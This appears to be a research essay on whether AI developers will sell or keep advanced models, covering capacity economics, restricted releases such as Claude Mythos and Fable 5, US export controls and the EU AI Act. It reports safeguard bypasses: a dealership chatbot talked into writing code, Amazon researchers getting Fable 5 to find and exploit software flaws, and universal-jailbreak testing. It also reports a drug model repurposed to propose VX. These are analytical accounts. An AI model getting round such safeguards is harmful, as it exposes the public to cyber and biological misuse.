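Selling everything would bring in $100 million, and keeping everything would bring in $114 million. So in this example, a developer that had to choose one or the other would keep its model, but one that could divide its capacity would sell most of that capacity. The table shows how the division changes if one of the figures changes.

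| Change | Units kept | Units sold | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | $144 million |
| Each unit sold earns $1.3 million | 20 | 80 | $164 million |
| Each unit sold earns $0.4 million | 100 | 0 | $114 million |
| Internal units after the first 40 are worth $1.1 million each | 100 | 0 | $150 million |
| The developer has only 40 units | 40 | 0 | $84 million |
| The developer has 200 units | 40 | 160 | $244 million |

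The fourth row gives a numerical example of the argument for keeping the model. The argument holds only if the developer has so many good uses for its AI that even the hundredth unit earns more when used in-house than when sold. Human-level AI would make that more likely, since it could think up new businesses and run them. But customers would also be willing to pay more for each unit, so better AI doesn't automatically favour keeping it.

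The last two rows show that a developer may stop selling just because it is short of computers. If human-level AI is very expensive to run at first, the developer may have only enough capacity for its own most valuable work. Outsiders could easily mistake this for a decision to keep the model permanently, but the developer would start selling it after building more data centres or making the model cheaper to run.

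All these figures hold only if selling the model doesn't reduce its value inside the company. That may not be true, since customers could use the model to compete with the developer's own businesses or to build a rival model. Selling 60 units brings in $30 million more than using them internally. If those sales cost the developer more than $30 million in lost advantage, it would do better to sell nothing. A developer that can forbid the most damaging uses may be able to avoid this loss and still sell the 60 units.

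### Reasons to sell

Close rivals make exclusive use less valuable. Suppose a developer needs a year to set up an insurance business around its model, and a rival puts a similar model on sale after three months. Other insurers will have had equally good AI for nine months by the time the new business opens, and the developer will have given up a year of model sales for very little. A rival's model also lowers the price the developer can charge, which on its own is a reason to keep more capacity for internal use. But the price would have to fall a long way before the developer earned more from a second-rate internal use than from selling to a customer.

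A developer also has to pay bills before its research earns money. In the example, suppose the company's internal work earns no money this year, and it owes $70 million for computers and can't borrow. It then has to sell 70 units instead of 60. The extra ten would have been worth $12 million internally but earn only $10 million from customers, so needing cash costs the company $2 million.

Anthropic's real bills are far larger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. That figure is somewhat below Monasterio's for all of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of the $800 billion. The payments are spread over years, so it could survive a few months without selling its newest model, particularly if it kept selling older ones. But it couldn't meet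 the commitments from savings while it waited for a research programme to pay off.

Investors want a return but have little reason to care whether it comes from customers or from the developer's own trading, so they are a weaker reason to sell than they may seem. They may also lack the votes to force a sale of the AI. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its seven founders will control the company through a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, and a separate trust will elect most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The directors could cite that duty to justify holding a model back or making its benefits widely available.

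Customers teach a developer things it can't easily learn on its own, because they try the model on work the developer's staff would never have thought of and complain when it fails. If these lessons were worth $0.3 million per unit sold, the total value of a sold unit would rise to $1.3 million, and the developer would keep only 20 units, as in the second row of the table.

Many uses also need something that only the customer has. A hospital has patient records and the legal right to treat patients, and a bank has a licence and its depositors' trust. A developer could buy a hospital or a bank, but it would be paying for the whole organisation to improve part of its work, and it would become subject to that industry's regulators. Selling AI to the hospital or bank is usually cheaper. This argument weakens only slowly as AI improves, because a developer whose model reasoned better than any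 banker would still need a banking licence.

Finally, the developer will probably be a company that already has customers. Traders on Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company* gave a 67% chance that AGI would come from a company whose main product involves selling API access to a model. The market's terms are loose, since they count Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. They also leave open whether the company would sell the AGI itself. But unlike a research laboratory without customers, a company with thousands of business customers would lose many of them to rivals if it stopped offering its better models.

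### What the companies have said and done

OpenAI began with something close to a plan to keep its AI. When an interviewer asked Sam Altman in spring 2019 how the company would make money, he said it had no idea, according to a 2024 AI Now Institute report by Merchant, a technology journalist. Altman said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn them a return.

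That answer leaves open what the system would suggest, and selling access to itself would be an obvious suggestion. In any case, OpenAI needed money before it would have such a system to ask. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion when Altman told a conference in October 2019 that OpenAI would need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). By June 2020, Fortune was reporting on the company's first product, an API that gave other firms access to its language models. So about a year after Altman's remark, OpenAI was selling AI that was nowhere near generally intelligent to fund its work towards general intelligence.

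OpenAI was still selling its models in September 2026, when it put GPT-6 Astra on general sale. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), the company said the model marked the beginning of the "AGI era", and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap". Astra may fall short of human-level AI, but if OpenAI had meant to stop selling its models at about this point, this release would have been a good time to do so.

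Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 to build one product, a safe AI much more capable than people, and to do nothing else until it was finished. This plan delayed sales to an extreme degree but didn't rule them out, since the superintelligence was itself supposed to be the product.

Sutskever has since become less sure about the delay. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said going straight to superintelligence was still the default. But he said SSI might change course because getting there might take a long time, and because there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people could see what it does. He added that engineers have made other technologies safer by putting them into use and correcting the failures, which is also a reason to sell a weaker system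 before a stronger one.

SSI's investors also appear to want a product sooner. In July 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia had just taken a substantial stake in SSI, which it described as having no product. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing capacity tenfold within 12 months. A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion in total and that some investors were thought to be pressing it to show progress towards a launch. One of them, Gavin Baker, said SSI intended to launch its first language model within days.

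An investor's remark about a launch is weak evidence that a product was ready. The reports about what the model can do are even weaker evidence, because they rest largely on rumour and an anonymous trial. The funding is more informative. Investors paid for two years of research without a product, so a company can put off selling for a while. But $7 billion is less than 1% of Anthropic's computing commitments, and a company that needed as much computing as Anthropic would find it much harder to raise the money without customers.

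A developer can also sell access to its model and still claim a share of what customers earn with it. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery, the company might earn money from licensing, intellectual property agreements, and prices that depend on results. Suppose a small drug company wants help with a compound that has a 10% chance of earning $1 billion. It can afford only $2 million now, but would instead agree to pay 3% of any earnings later. The second deal is worth $3 million to the developer on average, because it has a 10% chance of paying $30 million and a 90% chance of paying nothing.

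Such a deal gives the developer some of the profit it would have made by developing the drug itself, and leaves the clinical trials to a company that knows how to run them. A researcher who used the model for a few routine calculations could reasonably object to the same terms, because it is hard to say how much of a discovery came from the AI. Such deals are therefore most practical when the two companies negotiate in advance over one clearly defined project.

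### AI that improves AI

Anthropic has said more than most developers about using its models internally. In a June post reported by Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help.

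Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, because some of the code may be unimportant and research also has to wait for experiments to run. The figures do show that internal use is already valuable to Anthropic. But the company was selling Claude throughout this period, and the leading coding agent available to its engineers was also on sale to its rivals.

Mowshowitz interprets the October prospectus to mean that self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. If Anthropic believes this, it has a strong reason to give its own researchers as much computing capacity as they can use. It doesn't have a similar reason to stop selling, because in the same prospectus it asks investors to value a company that earns nearly all its money from customers,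 and those customers pay for the computers its researchers use.

The plan gives Anthropic most reason to refuse customers who want help developing leading language models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model on general sale. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage from the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic discloses its safety tests, saying that Anthropic had deliberately made Fable less effective at helping with this work. Examples included building systems for pre-training, spreading training over many computers, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic did this by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model itself, and users would get no sign that it had happened.

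Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic now sends requests that its filters flag to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Companies that use the API get a reason for the refusal.

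So Anthropic withdrew the secrecy and kept the limits. PYMNTS, summarising a report by The Information, described them as covering customers who develop their own AI software or hardware, which could suggest that they affected every company building on Claude. The system card's examples are much narrower. An application company that used Fable to write a contract-review tool would not be training a leading language model, and the filters shouldn't affect it unless they make a mistake. (Anthropic did warn that mistakes would become more common for a time.)

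This resembles the case in the computing example where a developer sells most of its capacity but forbids the use that would harm it most. Anthropic justified the limit on safety grounds, saying it worried about speeding up other developers that might not take equivalent precautions. It also cited national security. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, which it described as a standard rule in the industry. A company concerned only about safety and one concerned only about its lead would both want this limit, so we can't tell from the limit which concern matters more.

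Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would keep AI advancing and widen the gap in power. One critic quoted by Fortune proposed the reverse, that everyone except the leading developer should be able to use its best model for such research, to stop the frontier from advancing. That would work only if any rival that used the model to take the lead accepted the same rule, which seems unlikely without a law or an agreement. Still, a developer worried about the pace of AI could limit its own research as well as its customers'.

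### How far behind are the models on sale?

If developers were starting to keep their best models, the gap between what they use and what they sell should be growing. Interconnects roughly estimates that Fable 5 reached the public at least two months after training finished. It counts from when Anthropic first gave anyone access to a Mythos model, on which Fable is based, and admits that this measure is imperfect. Training must have ended before then, so the true gap may be longer. Anthropic may also have kept improving the model in the meantime, in which case the version it sold was newer than the estimate implies.

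Two months is short compared with the years a company would need to build most businesses around an exclusive model. Much of the delay also had causes other than a wish for exclusive use. Goldman reports that Anthropic at first considered Mythos models too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding flaws in software, and released Fable once it had confidence in the new safeguards. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it, and the public got the model on 9 July.

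OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model is harder to classify. No customer could use it when the company posted the model's results in October, so this was clearly internal use, although OpenAI gave the proofs away and gained publicity from them rather than money. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks later, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the earlier model went into it. The model behind December's Poincaré result was also internal. These cases show that OpenAI regularly has better models than it sells, but not that it intends to keep any of them to itself.

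A delay before sale and a decision not to sell look the same at first, and only the developer's later behaviour distinguishes them. A developer has delayed a sale if it offers the model once it has finished testing, made the model affordable to run and dealt with any government objections. It has decided not to sell if, after clearing those obstacles, it still uses the model only for its own research or businesses while rivals sell similar models. None of the 2026 cases meets the conditions for a decision not to sell.

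A developer could also take a middle course and sell each model only after it has a better one. Customers would eventually get every model, but they would always be one behind. OpenBrain does roughly this in *AI 2027*. A safety review that takes a fixed time could have the same result without anyone intending it.

A delay between building a model and releasing it matters more when progress is faster. Suppose that on some measure, such as the length of the tasks it can complete, AI doubles in ability every eight months. A two-month-old model would then be about 16% behind the newest one. If using AI to do AI research cut the doubling time to two months, the same delay would leave customers with half the ability that the developer had. The developer's own researchers and businesses would have a much larger advantage over everyone who rented the model, even though its release policy had not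 changed.

Release dates are therefore a poor guide to how much a developer is keeping for itself. A better guide would be the share of its computing capacity that runs finished models for its own staff, compared with the share that serves customers. Anthropic's total spending on computing doesn't show these shares, because it combines both with the cost of training new models. If the internal share rose for several years while customers were still waiting for capacity and offering to pay more, that would be good evidence that human-level AI was becoming worth more to its developer than to any buyer.

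## How does the form of the product affect decisions to release it?

A homework tutor may run on a model that can also break into a bank's computers. The tutor's maker can tell it to discuss only school subjects, but the model keeps its other abilities, and a determined student may get it to use them. Before releasing such a product, a developer therefore has to consider everything the model can do, as well as what the product is for.

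Specialised models aren't necessarily safe either. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company, described how they had changed the scoring of a model built only to design drug molecules, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

### What a developer can still control

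A specialised model lacks most of the abilities that make general models worrying. AlphaFold, for example, can't write an email that tricks a bank clerk. A developer that runs a specialised model on its own computers can also choose its customers, limit how much they use it, or shut the service down. The model could still be misused within its own field.

A general model behind a restricted interface keeps its general abilities, because the restrictions are outside the model. In December 2023, visitors to a California car dealership's website persuaded its ChatGPT-based sales assistant to write computer code. Instructions to the model, like the dealership's, are a weak barrier. Limits on the model's tools are stronger, since an assistant with no connection to an email account can't send an email, whatever a user persuades it to write. The seller can also change or withdraw one application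 while keeping its other products available.

Customers who use a model through an API write their own instructions and connect their own tools, so the developer can't know every use in advance. It can still filter requests, limit their number, ban a customer or switch the model off. Qian and colleagues explain that application companies usually upload their data and fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, which then run the result. The developer therefore has the same control over a customised version built this way, such as a legal assistant.

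Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the model's parameters, or weights. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and nobody can recall the copies. Khawam thinks export controls can still help, but only at certain chokepoints. The US government may not be able to do much more. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left it only a narrow legal path to regulating these models.

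| Form of access | What a misuser could reach | What the developer can limit after release | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model on the developer's computers | Abilities in one field | Customers, requests, amount of use | The whole service |
| General model behind a restricted interface | Any of the model's abilities, if the restrictions fail | Topics, tools, users | One application, or the model |
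| General model through an API | Most of its abilities, unless filters block them | Customers, requests, amount of use | A customer's access, or the model |
| Downloadable weights | All of its abilities | Almost nothing beyond the terms of the licence | Future versions only |

Developers can decide how specialised a model is separately from how people access it. For instance, MedGemma is specialised, but Google lets anyone download it. A downloadable model for designing molecules could be harder to control than a far more capable general model that its developer runs behind filters.

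### Would it be safer to release narrow systems first?

Drexler argues for separate services partly for safety reasons. A developer can give each component one task, limited computing power, and only the information the task requires. People or other programs can then inspect what passes between components. In a system that designs machines, one component might propose a pump, and another, trained separately to find faults, might look for ways the pump could fail. Drexler thinks arrangements like this reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI but don't solve it. He also warns that AI services could help people with bad intentions, or help someone build a dangerous general agent.

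Only part of this argument applies to products that share a general-purpose model. The developer can still limit the information and tools that each component receives. But the component that checks pumps may also be able to write malicious software, so safety depends on those limits working.

Sharing a model also makes the checks less independent. Suppose each checker misses one dangerous design in ten. Two checkers whose mistakes are unrelated will both miss only one in a hundred. But if they run on the same model, they may miss the same designs, and then the second check adds almost nothing.

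A more ambitious proposal is to pursue the benefits of AI without building general AI. Its supporters think specialised systems could provide nearly all the specific benefits people hope to get from general AI, such as treatments for ageing or better ways to limit climate change. If they are right, society could avoid the dangers of general AI without giving up much.

In a reply to Ngo's comments on Drexler's report, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned whether narrow services would be safe. He suggested that many services that increase risk need only technical problem-solving, while many that reduce it need high-level general reasoning, so the dangerous ones would tend to arrive first. Ngo called this a good point and withdrew part of his conclusion. The molecule model fits this pattern, since it could propose a nerve agent but couldn't help a government decide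 how to control the ingredients.

A purely protective service is harder to build in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in software. Which side benefits more may depend on who gets the tool first and how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find. This gives a developer a reason to choose its first users carefully.

A different objection is that buyers won't wait for narrow systems. When Benjamin M. asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why people didn't try to move investment into narrower AI, one reply pointed to Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools. Ngo had argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

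How much a company or institution loses by giving up general-purpose models depends on the market. A hospital loses little by using a specialised model to read retina images, since specialised models did better than general ones in Google's tests. A software company that gave up general-purpose models would fall behind its rivals almost at once. Keeping AI narrow in programming, where general models are strongest and some of the most serious dangers have appeared, would therefore require a law or an agreement.

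### From staged releases to selected users

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early attempt to put off the decision to release a full model. OpenAI said that people might use the model to produce misleading news or spam, so in February it published only the smallest version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. A developer can't take back weights once it has published them, so the delay was the only real safeguard. It gave OpenAI nine months to look for signs of misuse.

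Vetting users works much better when they don't receive a copy of the model. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and offered access through an API. It admitted customers from a waiting list and at first reviewed their apps before launch. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

By 2026, developers were selling models with some abilities blocked for the general public and unblocking those abilities for selected users. This approach assumes that the danger depends on the combination of user and task. For example, a security engineer can get help that the same model refuses to give other users.

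### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it didn't plan to put on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model and attributes its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws to its general ability in coding and reasoning. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

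One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted to give defenders a head start, so it opened the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

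The product had broad abilities, but Anthropic limited its purpose and its customers. Customers were supposed to use it for defensive work, such as testing their own systems for weaknesses. According to *Project Glasswing*, an online digest of the model's system card, filters checked these customers' requests for misuse but did not block them, so Anthropic was relying mainly on its choice of customers to prevent misuse.

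General release had to wait for better safeguards. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on an Opus model, which posed less risk. When it later expanded the project, Anthropic said it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to put abilities like these on general sale, and knew of no other developer that did.

Commentators disagreed about Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos to security researchers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* objected that the policy concentrated power in one private company and gave criminals and governments more reason to steal the model's weights. InfoQ (2026) reported that some Reddit commenters recalled GPT-2 and wondered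 whether the warnings were marketing.

The comparison with GPT-2 is unfair to Anthropic in one respect. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about misuse that might happen, whereas Anthropic could point to flaws that the software's maintainers had confirmed and fixed. The announcement may well have been good publicity, but that doesn't make the danger less real. Platformer's objection is harder to answer, because every form of restricted release leaves some people with an ability that others lack.

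### How the restricted model went on sale

Nine weeks later, Anthropic put the same class of model on general sale as Claude Fable 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request appears to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, it goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Flagged requests about AI research now go there too. Anthropic said requests were rerouted in fewer than 5% of sessions.

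The evidence for these safeguards was good but incomplete. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks entirely, and aims to make them take enough time and effort that they can be detected before anyone uses them widely.

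The limits on biology were especially broad, partly because of an experiment with adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Researchers asked several AI models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic's newest models did better than specialised protein models, though the company hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. A developer that tested its model only on the uses it planned to advertise could easily have missed this ability.

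Broad limits also block useful work. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, protein design tools, and the model matched or beat skilled people without human help. It produced strong candidates for drug design for nine of the study's 14 targets. An ordinary Fable customer who wanted similar help would mostly get answers from the older model.

A developer can remove particular safeguards for selected users without training a separate model. In June, Anthropic gave its cybersecurity partners the model without the limits on hacking. It also planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the limits on biology and chemistry but keep those on hacking, so a gene-therapy laboratory could get help with viruses but not with breaking into computers.

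According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the current versions still share one underlying model, and both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Only Mythos 5.2 requires an application. In October, Anthropic divided its cybersecurity verification programme into three levels of access so that security teams can apply for the one that suits their work.

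The two products therefore differ in what customers can get the model to do, but not in what it has learned. They should perform equally well on an ordinary contract or spreadsheet.

Customers give up some privacy for access, though. In June, Anthropic began requiring that all requests to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability be stored for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data. Storage may still be a problem for a bank or hospital whose own rules forbid suppliers to keep its records. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which monitoring runs on data that stays in the customer's systems.

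OpenAI has a similar policy in biology. It announced a special access programme alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, offering a less restricted version to approved customers in fields such as biodefence. Both companies give access to users with a legitimate need. This protects against strangers, but it would not stop a dishonest employee of an approved laboratory.

### How the US government intervened

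Developers no longer make release decisions alone. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a de facto licensing system for AI models in the United States. The system began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the order told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release.

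The order describes the framework as voluntary and says it does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the order couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system anyway, because that would have required a new law from Congress or authority under an existing one.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. Fable 5 had been released three days earlier. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get it to identify flaws in software despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

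The controls applied to the model, so every application that used it lost access, including contract-review and share-analysis tools that had nothing to do with hacking. Application companies had to switch to another model or wait. A company with a narrow product and a verified list of users might have excluded foreign nationals and kept serving everyone else, but a developer couldn't do that with millions of anonymous customers.

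Anthropic said its tests found no unique danger in what the Amazon researchers had done. It reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the controls withheld a model from customers over something they could already do with other available models.

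Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so officials could test the models and their safeguards.

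By contrast, OpenAI delayed its release at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, quotes Sam Altman's announcement on 26 June that GPT-5.6 would start as a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI told the government which partners were taking part. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad launch, which followed the next day.

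The term "licensing" fits only OpenAI's case well. OpenAI waited for approval before a general release, roughly as it would for a licence. Anthropic had already released its model, so the government's action was closer to a product recall. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger, and because Congress hadn't designed export controls for this purpose. Conner, who works for a think tank critical of the administration, accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, but wants courts and Congress to be able to review such actions.

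There is also a commercial objection. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. This objection is stronger the longer the delays last. GPT-5.6 was about two weeks late, which would seldom lose a large customer. But a developer that can't predict how long the next delay will last will struggle to promise customers a launch date.

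The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, as reported, it would not cover a small model that designs toxic molecules, but a tutoring application that ran on a new general-purpose model would have to wait for that model's release.

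### Europe's separate rules for models and uses

The EU's AI Act sets different duties for developers of general-purpose models and for companies that make or use AI for particular purposes. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Most must also document the model and give companies building applications on it the information they need to use it properly, though developers of free and open-source models are largely exempt.

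The law classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can contest the presumption. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These extra duties apply even if the model is open-source.

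The other rules depend on what an application does. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and classifies others as high-risk, including sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and, before selling the system, show that it meets the legal requirements.

Suppose a company uses an OpenAI model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. OpenAI has the duties for the model, and the company has those for the tool. The employer that uses the tool also has duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee it. If OpenAI sold the tool itself, it would have both providers' duties. A company that took a general chatbot and offered it for ranking applicants could also become legally responsible for a high-risk system, even if it never changed the model.

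EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, so the duties for models now apply well before most duties for applications.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | August 2027 |
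| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

This division handles the hiring tool well, but it could miss a dangerous specialised model. A model that only designs molecules probably isn't general-purpose under the Act, and drug discovery isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Other laws on chemicals and weapons would still apply to anyone who made the molecules, but there might be no requirement to test the model before publishing it.

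### Assess the model, each application, or both?

Suppose hospital doctors use an assistant that recommends drug doses and runs on a general-purpose model with strong abilities in biology. The assistant has two faults. The software around the model sometimes reads a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms, which makes the recommended dose 2.2 times too high. A user can also persuade the assistant to help design a dangerous virus.

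If the developer assesses only the model, it will probably discover the virus problem, because developers test their most capable models for such abilities. It won't discover the error with weights, which doesn't exist until an application company connects the model to a hospital's records.

If the application company assesses only the assistant, it could find the error by comparing the recommended doses with a few thousand past prescriptions. But it would have little reason to ask a dosing tool about viruses, and probably wouldn't employ anyone who could judge the answers. So it might approve a product that recommends doses very well but would be dangerous if even one malicious user had a hospital login.

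Assessing both would catch both faults, and needn't cost much more if the companies divide the work. Suppose testing for dangerous abilities costs $5 million, testing one application costs $100,000, and 200 applications use the same model. If every application company did both kinds of test, the total would be

200 × ($5 million + $0.1 million) = $1.02 billion

If the developer tested the model once and each application company tested only its own product, the total would be

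$5 million + 200 × $0.1 million = $25 million

The developer's results apply to all 200 applications only if none of them changes the model or its safeguards. A new screen layout for the dosing assistant wouldn't require another test for dangerous abilities, but fine-tuning the model on virus research or giving it control of laboratory equipment would. If ten of the 200 companies made changes like these and each needed another $5 million test, the total would rise to $75 million, still far below the cost of testing everything 200 times.

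The developer should also test the model with its safeguards switched off, and then test each set of safeguards it offers to customers. The bypass that the Amazon researchers found in June was a failure of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic could repair it with a new classifier without changing the model. A developer that publishes its weights can't make that repair, so it has to base its release decision on what the model can do without safeguards.
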